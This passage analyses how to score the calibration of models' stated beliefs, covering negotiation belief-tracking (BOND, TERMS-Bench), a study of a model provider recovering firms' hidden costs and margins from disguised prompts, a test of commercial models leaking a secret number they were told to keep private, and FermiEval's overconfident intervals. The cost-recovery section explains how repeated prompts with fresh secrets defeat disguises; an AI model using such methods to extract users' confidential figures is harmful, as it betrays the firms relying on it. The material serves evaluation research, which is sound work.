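Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, directly score the probabilities a model assigns. They use CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues in which two people planning a camping trip divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each person privately ranks the three goods, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. There are six possible rankings, so a belief about the other person's ranking is a list of six probabilities that add up to 1. The model is an adversary in the sense that it reads real conversations and tries to infer a ranking that one participant kept private, but the participants never bargained with it.

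The system, BOND, has two stages. In the first, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the "teacher", rates how well the dialogue so far fits each of the six rankings. A Bayesian formula multiplies the previous probabilities by these ratings and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the second stage, Cui and Lin train a "student" of the same size to write out the probabilities itself, followed by its next move. They tested both on 1,054 turns from 150 dialogues kept out of training.

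The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the six probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct ranking and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Assigning equal probabilities to all six rankings scores 5/36, or 0.139, and certainty about a wrong ranking scores 0.333. The teacher scored 0.085 and the student 0.114, so both had learned something from the dialogue. A general model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities.

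The comparison with the larger model is not entirely fair, because that model did not state probabilities. Cui and Lin asked it for a ranking five times and used the share of answers for each ranking, so its probabilities could only be multiples of 20%. If a model answered completely at random, the sampling noise from five draws would worsen its expected score by 1/36, from 0.139 to 0.167. The larger model's 0.194 is still worse than that, but about half of the gap between its score and the 0.139 for equal probabilities could come from the way its beliefs were measured.

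The student's highest-probability ranking had an average probability of 72.5% but was correct only 51.8% of the time. The student was therefore overconfident by about 21 percentage points. Its Brier score was still better than that of equal probabilities, because the score also depends on how informative the probabilities are, and the student's were informative enough to make up for the overconfidence. Clustering within dialogues can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the hit rate would be only about 4 points even if each dialogue counted as one observation.

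One possible cause is how the teacher rates the dialogue. It rates the whole dialogue again at every turn, because ratings based on one message at a time gave worse results than equal probabilities. Applied literally, the formula then counts an early remark several times. Suppose a remark is twice as likely under one ranking as under each of the other five. Counting it once raises that ranking's probability from 17% to 29%, and counting it twice raises it to 44%, with no new evidence. Cui and Lin weaken the ratings before using them, which counteracts this, so the explanation would need its own test.

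The method can be adapted to a price limit, which has no fixed list of six answers. A tester could divide the price range into bands, ask for a probability for each, and use the 10% and 90% quantiles as the ends of an 80% interval. That interval could then be scored like any other.

### What narrow and wide beliefs cost

A buyer loses money with intervals that are too narrow and with intervals that are too wide. Suppose the buyer values a good at 200 and can make one final offer. As in the bicycle example, the seller's minimum is spread evenly from 60 to 100, and the seller accepts any offer at or above it. If the offer fails, the buyer gains nothing. For an offer p between 60 and 100, the average gain is

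(200 − p) × (p − 60) / 40

The first factor is what the buyer keeps if the deal goes through, and the rest is the chance that it does. A small increase in the offer p changes the average gain in proportion to 260 − 2p, which is positive for every p below 130. The buyer should therefore raise the offer to 100, where the seller is certain to accept. Any higher offer only reduces what the buyer keeps, so a buyer with the right belief offers 100 and earns 100.

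Now suppose the buyer believes the minimum lies between 75 and 85. By the same reasoning, it offers 85, the lowest price it thinks every seller would accept, and expects to earn 115. But only sellers with minimums from 60 to 85 accept, which is 25/40 of them, or 62.5%, so the buyer earns 115 × 0.625 = 71.9 on average. It saves 15 on each deal but loses 37.5% of the deals.

A buyer that believes the minimum lies between 20 and 140 thinks an offer p will be accepted with probability (p − 20)/120. It therefore maximises (200 − p) × (p − 20)/120, which peaks at p = 110, halfway between 20 and 200. Every seller accepts that offer, and the buyer earns 90. It overpays by 10 because it allows for minimums higher than any seller has.

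All three beliefs are centred on 80, so TERMS-Bench's error measure would be the same for all three buyers. Their central 80% intervals are 64 to 96, 76 to 84 and 32 to 128, the same three scored earlier. The interval score ranked the widest last, but in this negotiation the buyer with the narrowest belief loses more than the buyer with the widest, because the loss from an error depends on the decision.

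The buyer's best offer also depends on its value, V. If the buyer believes the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from a to b, its best offer is (V + a)/2 or b, whichever is smaller. The table applies this rule to buyers with different values.

| Value to buyer | Right belief: offer, gain | Too narrow: offer, gain | Too wide: offer, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90, 22.5 | 85, 21.9 | 70, 12.5 |
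| 150 | 100, 50.0 | 85, 40.6 | 85, 40.6 |
| 200 | 100, 100.0 | 85, 71.9 | 110, 90.0 |
| 300 | 100, 200.0 | 85, 134.4 | 140, 160.0 |

When the good is worth 120 to the buyer, the narrow belief costs it almost nothing, while the wide one costs it nearly half the possible gain. At this value, the wide belief leads the buyer to offer too little instead of too much. The buyer has little to gain from any deal, so it gambles on the very cheap sellers it believes exist, offers 70 and usually fails. At 150, both mistaken buyers happen to offer 85. Above 150, the narrow belief is worse, because each lost deal costs more as the good becomes more valuable, whereas the wide belief never leads the buyer to overpay by more than 40.

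Because the buyer gets only one offer, a refusal does more harm than it would in most negotiations. With several rounds left, a buyer who starts at 85 can raise its offer after a refusal. In TERMS-Bench, the program can walk away only after a grace period, and only from an offer that violates its limit, so an early low offer carries little risk.

### Whether offers follow the stated belief

The calculations assume that the buyer acts on its belief, but a language model may state a sensible interval and make an offer that has little to do with it. TERMS-Bench's answer format gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because the model writes its price before its belief, so the stated estimate can't influence the offer it accompanies. Both may still come from the same earlier reasoning. BOND's student, by contrast, writes its probabilities first.

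Cui and Lin compared offers with beliefs directly by calculating the best of the 64 possible divisions of the packages for each belief. The 70-billion-parameter model made a readable offer on 679 turns, and 31.1% of these offers matched the best division under the ranking it considered most likely. That is far more than random choice would produce, but most offers remain unexplained. The calculation gives the other person's points the same weight as the model's own, so a model that bargained selfishly would often fail the test even if it used its belief perfectly.

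The same comparison for the student covers 181 turns with a clear decision. The student's move matched the calculated one about 42% of the time, both when its favourite ranking was correct (49 of 116 turns) and when it was wrong (27 of 65). In the other 67 turns where the ranking was correct, the student still made a different move. Cui and Lin also replaced the student's stated probabilities to see whether its move would change, and concluded that its beliefs had only limited control over its actions.

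The only interval for the limit in TERMS-Bench comes from a related experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the model a summary of what a perfect Bayesian observer would believe at each point in a negotiation. The summary included the average and a 90% interval for the limit, along with probabilities for the urgency and stance. They then measured how much of the gap the summary closed between the model's usual earnings and those of a reference strategy, which acts on the same Bayesian belief and also knows the program's rules.

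For Claude Opus 4.7, the summary closed 1% of the distance. Given the counterpart's exact limit, urgency and stance, it did better than the reference strategy. The model could evidently exploit an exact limit, but it gained almost nothing from a correct range. The summary closed 18% of the distance for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. GPT-4o-mini earned slightly less with the summary than without it. Its estimates of the limit were the worst in the table, but better ones would hardly have helped, since even the exact figures closed only about 2% of its distance. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small gain from the summary can also mean that the information was worth little against that counterpart. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the interval from that of the other items in the summary.

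With little extra work, a test of stated intervals could also compare the buyer's actual final offer with the best offer its interval implies. The tester can calculate the best offer from the interval and the good's value to the buyer, which the tester knows. If the probability is spread evenly, the full range extends beyond a central 80% interval by an eighth of the interval's width on each side, so an interval of 64 to 96 implies a full range of 60 to 100. For a buyer who values the good at 200, the rule for the best offer then gives 100.

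Some offers contradict the stated interval however the probability is spread. A buyer who states an interval of 64 to 96 assigns at most a 10% chance to the seller's minimum being below 64. By that estimate, a final offer of 60 would earn the buyer at most 14 on average, while a final offer of 96 would earn about 94. A comparison this strict works only for final offers, because a low offer in an early round may be a bargaining tactic.

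The tester can get stronger evidence by changing the interval while keeping the conversation the same. The model gets an interval of 76 to 84 in one run and 32 to 128 in another, and makes a final offer each time. If the buyer's value is 200, the offers should be about 85 and 110. If they are the same, the interval isn't guiding the model's offers, and better calibration won't earn the buyer any more. Better calibration could still help a person who reads the interval and makes the offer.

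## Estimating a firm's hidden costs from disguised prompts

In TERMS-Bench, the adversary learns about a hidden limit from the prices the other side offers. The provider of a cloud language model could similarly learn its customers' hidden numbers from their prompts. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a provider can recover when small firms disguise their numbers before sending them. The main results come from an attacker that is a statistical program, and language models played only a small part. The paper reports hit rates, the share of estimates that come close enough to the truth, but no coverage for intervals around those estimates.

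### Firms with known costs

One of the study's firms sells a jacket for $104.03. The jacket costs the firm $90.01, so its gross margin, the share of the price left after the unit cost, is 13.5%. If the firm asks a chatbot which of its products has the lowest margin, the chatbot's provider sees both dollar amounts. Disguise software replaces them before the prompt leaves the firm and keeps what it needs to translate the answer back. The table shows the jacket under the four main disguises in the study.

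| Disguise | How it works | Price shown | Cost shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | Multiplies every amount by one secret factor between 0.1 and 10 | 195.47 | 169.13 |
| Separate scaling | Multiplies each amount by its own secret factor | 195.47 | 31.18 |
| Order-preserving substitution | Swaps amounts for others in the same order, using a secret map | 4,509.19 | 4,416.86 |
| Preempt (released code) | Adds random noise to each amount | 298 | 81 |

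The provider knows how each disguise works but not the secret factors, maps or noise. It also has a table of typical prices, unit costs and margins for each sector and product type, including the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The firm and its jacket are invented. Real firms' unit costs and margins aren't public, so nobody could score estimates made from real prompts. Li and colleagues therefore generated 300 firms in six sectors, from bakeries to construction subcontractors. They took typical margins from US tax statistics for five sectors and from an industry table for the sixth, IT consulting, but they assumed the spread of prices within a product type. The hit rates describe these simulated firms, and real ones could be easier or harder to attack.

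An attacker can guess some margins and costs correctly without using the numbers in the prompt. The prior-only baseline measures how often this happens. It uses only the firm's sector and product type, and always answers with the typical margin and unit cost for that type. A margin estimate counts as a hit if it is within 5 percentage points of the true margin, and a cost estimate if it is within 10% of the true cost. For the jacket, that means a margin estimate from 8.5% to 18.5% or a cost estimate from about $81 to $99. The baseline hits 28.1% of margins and 16.0% of unit costs, so an attacker that recovers 28% of margins does no better than guessing from the product type.

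### From one prompt to sixteen

The default attacker is Bayesian. It draws thousands of combinations of price and cost from a distribution based on the table. For most of the disguises, it then weights each combination by how likely the disguise was to produce the numbers shown from that combination. Its estimate is the weighted median.

With a single prompt, shared scaling protects no margins because the common factor cancels, so (195.47 − 169.13) / 195.47 is also 13.5%. Under the other three disguises, the attacker hits between 27.5% and 32.5% of margins, close to the baseline. But small gains can fail to show up in hit rates. With order-preserving substitution, the attacker's hit rate is only one point above the baseline's, but its average margin error is 11.4 points, compared with 13.3 for the baseline. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes dividing a method's average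 error by a benchmark's, so that 1 means no improvement. Here the ratio is 0.86. Dividing the averages is safer than dividing the errors in each case, because the baseline will sometimes be almost exactly right, which makes the ratio for that case enormous.

Under order-preserving substitution, margin recovery rises when a firm asks about the same numbers repeatedly and the software draws a new secret each time. It goes from 25.0% after one prompt (45 of 180 estimates) to 59.4% after 16 (107 of 180), compared with a baseline of 20.0% for the same products. The test follows one product from each of 60 firms under three random disguises, so Li and colleagues resampled whole firms to get a 95% range of 23.9 to 45.0 points for the 34.4-point gain. On newly generated firms the gain was 22.8 points, so its size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain either result.

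Repeated prompts help the attacker because each new secret gives it another independent view of the same number. This is easiest to see with scaling. Suppose the jacket's cost appears as 169.13 in one prompt and 31.18 in another, each time multiplied by a new factor between 0.1 and 10. The 169.13 puts the true cost between $16.91 and $1,691.30, and the 31.18 puts it between $3.12 and $311.80. Together they leave $16.91 to $311.80. If the logarithm of the factor is spread evenly between ln a and ln b, the average width of the remaining range after n prompts, in natural logarithms, is

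width = 2 × ln(b/a) / (n + 1)

With factors from 0.1 to 10, the width of the range falls from 4.61 after one prompt, when the top is 100 times the bottom, to 0.54 after 16 prompts, when the top is about 1.7 times the bottom. Apart from rounding, the range always contains the true cost, so its coverage is 100%.

Reusing one secret for all 16 prompts largely prevents the gain. Li and colleagues tested order-preserving substitution against an attacker that models all of a firm's products together. The attacker's result rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with new secrets, but only to 24.4% with a reused one.

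### What the language models added

Li and colleagues tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, on single prompts but used none in the tests with repeated prompts. Both are open-weight models from 2024. Each model read the text with the numbers masked and inferred the firm's sector, its product types, the price level of its city and whether it sold at a premium or a discount. The Bayesian program then moved its starting distribution up or down to match these inferences.

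Reading the text raised the hit rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, for unit costs. However, the simulated text contained little useful information. Even giving the program the city's true price level directly added at most 2.3 points. The result therefore doesn't show how much a stronger model could infer from a real firm's prompts, which may mention suppliers, wages or recent losses.

The models did worse when they guessed margins from the masked text without the Bayesian program, scoring 17.7% and 20.4% against the baseline's 28.1%. The baseline had an advantage, though, because it had the true sector and product type, which the models had to infer. In the combined attack, the models only shifted the starting distribution, and the program set its width. The study therefore offers no evidence on how well a language model judges its own uncertainty.

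### The intervals behind a hit rate

A hit rate is how often an interval contains the truth when the tester sets the interval's width. After 16 prompts, an interval extending 5 points on either side of the attacker's margin estimate contains the truth 59.4% of the time. But the attacker didn't choose that width, so the hit rate doesn't show whether the attacker can tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

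Suppose two attackers each estimate 60 out of 100 margins correctly. The first gives 4-point intervals for the 60 firms whose margins it has worked out and 40-point intervals for the rest. The second gives 20-point intervals for all 100. Both could have 80% coverage, but the first is more dangerous because anyone who sees its intervals can tell which firms it has exposed. Coverage and the interval score together would reveal this difference.

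The Bayesian attacker could supply 80% intervals with almost no extra work, using the 10% and 90% quantiles of its weighted values as the bounds. Li and colleagues examine these quantiles for another of their attackers, but only to check that an approximate calculation agrees with an exact one. The two agree to within 1.2 percentage points of margin on twelve small cases. Even an exact calculation can give intervals with poor coverage if the attacker's assumptions are wrong.

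The default attacker's 80% intervals may be too narrow. Its starting distribution has only 0.75 times the spread of the middle half of values in the table. The team chose this factor and the distribution's shape because they gave the best hit rates on a separate set of firms, but a setting that improves single estimates can make the intervals overconfident. If margins have the spread shown in the table, the attacker's 80% interval before it reads any prompt would contain only about 70% of them (72% if the margins follow a normal curve on the attacker's scale, and 69% if they follow the attacker's own heavier-tailed curve).

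The study's closest thing to a coverage figure comes from the table. Its band from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval that even the prior-only attacker could state. 22.7% of firms fall outside the band, so coverage is 77.3%, close to 80%. Coverage is zero by definition for the firms outside the band, and the baseline hits none of the margins on their products. The default attacker hits at most 8.2% of those margins from one prompt, except under shared scaling.

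One interval from each of the study's 250 test firms would be enough to detect a true coverage of 70%, but not 75%.

### When intervals misstate the leak

A tester can measure leakage by how much an attacker's intervals shrink after it sees the prompts, but only if the intervals are calibrated. Suppose unit costs are spread evenly from $60 to $100, and an attacker can tell from the disguised numbers whether a cost is below or above $80. The table compares the prior-only interval with the intervals of three attackers that have all learned which half the cost is in.

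| Attacker | Interval for a cost in the lower half | Width | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-only | 64 to 96 | 32 | 80% | 36 |
| Calibrated | 62 to 78 | 16 | 80% | 18 |
| Too narrow | 68 to 72 | 4 | 20% | 36 |
| Too wide | 54 to 86 | 32 | 100% | 32 |

The calibrated attacker's interval is half as wide as the baseline's, which correctly reflects the leak. The overconfident attacker's interval is an eighth as wide as the baseline's, so width alone suggests that it learned more, but it has no more information than the calibrated attacker and its interval score is no better than the baseline's. The underconfident attacker's interval is as wide as the baseline's, so a tester who compares only widths would conclude that nothing had leaked.

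Hit rates can't distinguish the three attackers either. If each uses the middle of its interval as its estimate, all three have the same estimates and hit about 81% of costs under the 10% rule, compared with 40% for the baseline. The hit rate reveals the leak in this example but doesn't show which attacker's stated uncertainty is trustworthy.

Both kinds of distortion appear in an experiment by Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them to keep it private, and asked them for harmless outputs such as lists of random numbers. They then used separate decoders to try to infer the secret from the replies. The best decoders were small language models trained for the task. These are adversaries, but they assign a probability to each digit instead of stating intervals.

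The measure is called channel entropy. For each digit, it takes −log₂ of the probability the decoder gave to the true value, averages this over many secrets, and then adds the averages for the digits. A decoder that is certain and right scores 0 bits. For a two-digit secret, a decoder that gives all hundred numbers equal probability scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

Against GPT-5.4 nano, one decoder scored between 10.65 and 11.52 bits, depending on the instructions for keeping the secret, which is much worse than a uniform guess. A decoder can score this badly by putting high probability on wrong answers. Suppose it puts 90% on one digit, spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining nine, and is right one time in ten. It then scores 5.86 bits per digit, or 11.7 for two. Its probabilities imply only about 1.6 bits of remaining uncertainty across both digits, so a tester who trusted them would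 report a leak of 5 bits when nothing had leaked.

The decoder could have scored exactly 6.64 bits by ignoring the replies, so a higher score doesn't mean that the replies made the secret safer. On average, the decoder's score equals the uncertainty that an ideal observer of the same replies would still have, plus a penalty for using the wrong probabilities. A poor score may therefore come from a well-protected secret or from a bad decoder. The GPT-5.4 nano figures are also imprecise because they rest on only ten held-out secrets.

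For Claude Opus 4.6, the distortion may go the other way. The best decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test, yet the lowest channel entropy was 2.06 bits, equivalent to giving the right number a probability of about 24%. Fairoze and colleagues chose the best result for each measure separately, so the two figures may come from different decoders. But if 2.06 bits was the lowest score, the decoder that was always right scored at least that much, so it was far less sure of its answers than it should have been.

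### A 2-dollar cost and a 2,000-dollar cost

The cost study needs a common scale for very different products. Its typical prices and margins imply a unit cost of about $1.60 for a pastry and $2,100 for a lot of building materials. If a tester averaged the errors in dollars, the pastry would hardly count. The 10% rule uses the percentage error instead. For an estimate x and a true value y,

percentage error = |x − y| / y

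An error of 10% is then 16 cents for the pastry and $210 for the building materials. The measure is popular in business. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a survey published in 1982 in which 9% of respondents used it, and three later surveys in which 44% to 52% did. Unlike the range-normalised error in TERMS-Bench, it doesn't depend on an agreed price range.

Mean percentage error gives equal percentage errors equal weight, and this choice can determine which predictions rank higher. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) gives an example with predictions for areas of different sizes. Every error falls except the one for the smallest area, yet the mean percentage error rises from 2 to 2.5, while a measure that gives large areas more weight falls from 11.08 to 2.9. The second measure is more useful to a planner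 who cares about the total. For leakage, equal weight seems fairer, because a bakery's costs matter as much to its owner as a builder's do to the builder.

A more basic fault of percentage error is that it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A positive estimate below the true value is always off by less than 100%, while an estimate above it can be off by any percentage. If the true cost is $10, an estimate of $5 has an error of 50% and an estimate of $20 has an error of 100%, although both are off by a factor of two.

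The measure also works poorly when the true value is near zero. If an item costs 1 cent and the attacker estimates 51 cents, the percentage error is 5,000%, and a few such items can dominate an average. If the true value is zero, the error is undefined. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses a variant for sales forecasts that sets the error to x/(1 + x) when the forecast is x and nothing sells, but this variant favours low answers even more strongly. When the true value may be positive or negative, *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) shows that the best estimate can be zero or very close to it, because such an estimate keeps the error at about 100% and avoids larger ones.

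### Why low estimates win

An attacker that wants the lowest average percentage error should answer below its own median. Let p(y) be its belief about the cost, written as a probability density. The expected error is

E = ∫ |x − y| × p(y)/y dy

This is the ordinary absolute error, except that the probability of each possible cost y is divided by y, which gives low costs extra weight. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best estimate here is the median of the reweighted belief.

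The answer is simple if the belief is lognormal, meaning that z = ln y follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Dividing by y multiplies the curve by e^(−z), and the exponent becomes

−(z − μ)²/(2σ²) − z = −(z − (μ − σ²))²/(2σ²) + constant

This is a normal curve with the same width, centred on μ − σ² instead of μ. The median of the original belief is exp(μ), but the estimate with the lowest expected percentage error is exp(μ − σ²). West (2020) derives this result in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* and notes that this estimate is the mode, or most likely single value, of the lognormal distribution.

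Suppose an attacker's median estimate of a unit cost is 100 dollars and σ is 1, so its central 80% interval runs from about 28 to 360 dollars. The table shows the average error this distribution implies for each of three answers.

| Estimate | Average percentage error | Average absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the median) | 113% | 0.80 |
| 36.80 (the best for percentage error) | 68% | 1.17 |
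| Almost 0 | about 100% | Very large |

An answer of 36.80 gets the lowest percentage error, even though the true cost is above it about 84% of the time. Even a useless answer near zero has a lower percentage error than the honest median. If σ is above about 1.28, the best answer for percentage error falls below the lower bound of the attacker's 80% interval. A tester could mistake this for a contradiction, but the point estimate and the interval are each the best possible under their own scoring rules.

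Gneiting demonstrates the problem in a simulation of a volatile asset whose value is often close to zero. The average error, as a multiple of the actual value, is about 258,000 for a forecaster who knows how the values arise and gives their true mean, about 14,000 for one who always answers 0.05, and 1 for one who always answers 0.0000000001. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022), on predicting the performance of computer programs, warns that selecting models by relative error also favours those that predict too low.

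The Bayesian attacker in the cost study would be an extreme case. Its starting belief about the logarithm of a price has heavier tails than a normal curve, and West points out that the reweighting then fails because the total weight is infinite. Under such a belief, every positive estimate has an infinite expected percentage error, so zero is the best estimate by that measure. Li and colleagues avoid this by reporting the median and by counting hits, which treats an estimate that is 2,000% too high as a miss, the same as one that is 20% too low.

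### Equal penalties for half and double

The log ratio, ln(x/y), removes the bias towards low answers. If the true cost is 10 dollars, estimates of 5 and 20 have log ratios of −0.69 and +0.69, so their absolute errors are equal. An attacker can't improve its score with answers near zero, because the error grows without limit as the estimate shrinks. The best estimate is the attacker's median, because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is in the middle. The average signed log ratio also shows whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

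Symmetric percentage error divides the error by the average of the estimate and the true value. If the true value is $10, estimates of $5 and $20 both have an error of 66.7%. The name is misleading for errors in dollars, because estimates of $5 and $15 are both off by $5 but have percentage errors of 66.7% and 40%. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists a 1999 paper by Goodwin and Lawton titled "On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE", where MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error.

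For small errors, symmetric percentage error and the log ratio are almost the same. For large ones they differ greatly, because the symmetric measure can't exceed 200% for positive numbers. An estimate that is 100 times too high has an error of 196%, and one that is 1,000 times too high has an error of 199.6%. The base-10 log ratios of these estimates are 2 and 3, so the log ratio is the better choice when an attacker may be wrong by whole orders of magnitude.

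The log ratio still requires positive numbers and magnifies trivial errors in small amounts. A 51-cent estimate for a 1-cent item is wrong by a factor of 51, although the 50-cent difference may not matter. A tester can set a minimum size for the costs or also report the errors in dollars.

The choice of measure hardly matters when the tolerance is only 10%. The study's rule accepts estimates from 0.9 to 1.1 times the true value, which correspond to log ratios from −0.105 to +0.095.

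A tester also has to specify which single estimate the attacker should give. Gneiting argues that a forecaster should either know the scoring formula in advance or be asked for a specific figure, such as the mean or the median. If the tester asks for a "best guess" and scores it by percentage error, a low answer could reflect either a low belief or a sensible response to the score. Asking for the median and scoring it by the log ratio avoids this ambiguity.

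An error relative to a benchmark instead shows whether the attacker's estimates are better than those based on other information. The prior-only baseline is one such benchmark for leakage. OpenEstimate, a test of statistical estimation, compares models with estimates from a few real samples.

### Margins and intervals

Margins are already proportions, so an error in percentage points means the same for a pastry and a batch of building materials. Percentage error would be a worse measure because it exaggerates small differences when margins are low. If the true margin is 2% and the estimate is 4%, the percentage error is 100%, although the two figures differ by 2 cents per dollar of sales. If a product sells at cost, its margin is zero and the percentage error is undefined. The cost study avoids this case because its generated margins stay between 1% and 97%, but real firms sometimes sell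 at a loss.

The percentage error also depends on whether the tester scores the margin or the cost as a share of the price. If the true margin is 10%, the cost is 90% of the price. An attacker's estimate of a 20% margin implies a cost share of 80%. The percentage error is then 100% for the margin and 11% for the cost share, though both estimates are off by 10 percentage points.

An estimate can be a hit on the margin but a miss on the cost, even if the attacker knows the price. A typical bakery product has a margin of 58%, so its cost is 42% of the price. A margin error of 5 points changes the cost estimate by 5/42, or 12%, which is just outside the 10% rule. For typical IT consulting, with a margin of 24%, the same error changes the cost estimate by 6.6%. The two hit rates therefore measure different kinds of success, and a tester shouldn't average them.

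Coverage avoids these problems because it only records whether the true cost lies between the bounds. An interval of $1.80 to $2.30 for a $2 cost is a hit, and so is $1,800 to $2,300 for a $2,000 cost. Taking logarithms of the bounds and the true cost changes neither result. Only comparing the intervals' widths requires a common scale, such as the logarithmic one in QuantSightBench.

The same holds when the tester converts costs into margins. If the attacker knows that the jacket sells for $104.03 and gives an 80% interval of $80 to $100 for its cost, the interval for the margin is 3.9% to 23.1%. The cost interval contains the true cost, $90.01, exactly when the margin interval contains the true margin, 13.5%.

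## Orders of magnitude and the repair of narrow intervals: FermiEval

FermiEval, a benchmark from October 2025, puts every answer on a logarithmic scale, so a number in the trillions counts no more than a number in the tens. The models it tests answer general estimation questions, and nobody is hiding the answers from them. Unlike the models in TERMS-Bench and the cost study, they state their own intervals, which are far too narrow. Epstein and colleagues also tested two repairs. The better one would work on an adversary's intervals too, as long as the other side doesn't change how it hides its number.

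### Intervals in powers of ten

The questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and call for the kind of rough estimate associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. One example is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is 13, the exponent in 10^13, or ten trillion. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to fit the repairs and another 500 to test them.

For each question, the model may reason briefly and must then give two whole numbers, L and U, that define an interval from 10^L to 10^U. The nominal levels are 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%, so the results are only indirect evidence about 80% intervals.

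Whole-number bounds should make an honest model's intervals slightly too wide. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% to the exponents 12, 13 and 14. Its central 90% interval must run from 12 to 14, because dropping either end would leave out more than 5% on that side. That interval contains 100% of the model's probability, so the whole-number format can't explain coverage below the nominal level.

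Wrong answer keys could explain some of the shortfall, since the keys are themselves rough estimates and a wrong one can make a good interval count as a miss. But about a third of the keys would have to be wrong to explain all of it.

### Coverage that hardly moves

On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the 90% intervals contained it 63% of the time, the 95% intervals 59% and the 99% intervals 64%. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so shortfalls of 27 to 36 points are too large to be due to chance.

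The model seems to have given much the same ranges whichever confidence level the prompt named, and its interval scores also suggest this. The average score almost exactly doubled between the 90% and 95% levels, from 27.92 to 55.58, and the penalty for each unit of a miss also doubles between those levels. If the misses were about as large at both levels, nearly all of the score came from misses rather than width.

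The paper's text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-3-mini, but its table of scores has a column for Grok 4 Fast instead of Grok-3-mini. Three open-weight models were overconfident too. All of these models were small, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

Newer models' intervals still contain the true value less often than they should. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test, no model's 90% intervals reached 80% coverage. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals around population statistics such as smoking rates and salaries. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at only 9.5%.

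These figures are even lower than FermiEval's, but the wording of the questions may partly explain this. One prompt asks for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with "a 95% confidence interval". A model could reasonably take this to mean the small sampling error of a large survey, when the tester wanted the model's own uncertainty about the figure. Asking for quantiles of the model's belief avoids this ambiguity too.

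### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues suggest an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They assume that a model has a belief spread over many possible answers but uses only a slice of it in each query. The slice contains a share β of the probability, and the model treats it as the whole belief. The slice's position varies at random from query to query.

Suppose the buyer's model assigns equal probability to every seller's minimum from 60 to 100 dollars, and β is 0.65. Each slice is 26 dollars wide. If the slice in one query runs from 66 to 92, the model cuts a tenth off each end and gives an 80% interval of 68.60 to 89.40. It is 20.80 dollars wide, so it contains the minimum for 52% of sellers.

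The same calculation works for any belief. Let F(x) be the probability that the answer is at most x, and let the slice begin where F equals I. For an interval that should leave out a probability of α, the stated bounds satisfy

F(L) = I + βα/2

F(U) = I + β(1 − α/2)

Subtracting the first from the second gives β(1 − α). Coverage is therefore β times the nominal level, provided that the model's full belief is itself calibrated. (The paper's appendix has (1 − α)/β at this point, which doesn't follow from its own definitions.)

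GPT-4o-mini's coverage implies a β of 0.70 at the 90% level, 0.62 at 95% and 0.65 at 99%. If β were the same at every level, coverage should rise by a tenth between the 90% and 99% levels, for example from 59% to 65%. Observed coverage falls and then rises, but the expected change is only about 6 points and each figure has a standard error of 2 points. A constant β fits the data about as well as a model that ignores the requested level.

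Asking for intervals at lower confidence levels would help distinguish the two explanations. With a β of 0.65, coverage should be about 52% for 80% intervals and 33% for 50% intervals. If the model gives the same range whatever the level, coverage should stay above 60% for both. The test could use FermiEval's questions with only the prompt changed.

The hypothesis also explains very low coverage poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage of 9.5% would mean that the model takes account of only about a tenth of what it believes. A simpler explanation is that its beliefs are wrong. On American health questions, the models in Hobor and colleagues' test gave a median estimate of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Intervals centred that far off can miss the true value even if the model takes account of everything it believes.

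### Asking the same question many times

If the tunnel hypothesis is right, a tester can recover the full interval from many narrow ones. In the bicycle example, the hypothesis implies that one seller's stated lower bounds are spread evenly between 62.60 and 76.60 dollars, and the upper bounds between 83.40 and 97.40. The 10% quantile of the lower bounds is then 64 and the 90% quantile of the upper bounds is 96, which are the bounds of the honest 80% interval.

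Averaging the bounds would not work, because the averaged interval, 69.60 to 90.40, is as narrow as each of the originals.

The recovery works for any β. F(L) is spread evenly from αβ/2 to 1 − β + αβ/2, a range of length 1 − β. Its α/2 quantile is

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

β cancels, so the tester doesn't need to know how much of its own belief the model leaves out. The same holds for the upper bound.

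Epstein and colleagues prove this but report no experiment on it. The result depends on the slices varying as the hypothesis requires. With a β of 0.65, the lower bounds should vary by 14 dollars from query to query, which a tester can check by repeating the query 20 or 30 times. If the model gives nearly the same bounds every time, the interval built from their quantiles will be as narrow as the original.

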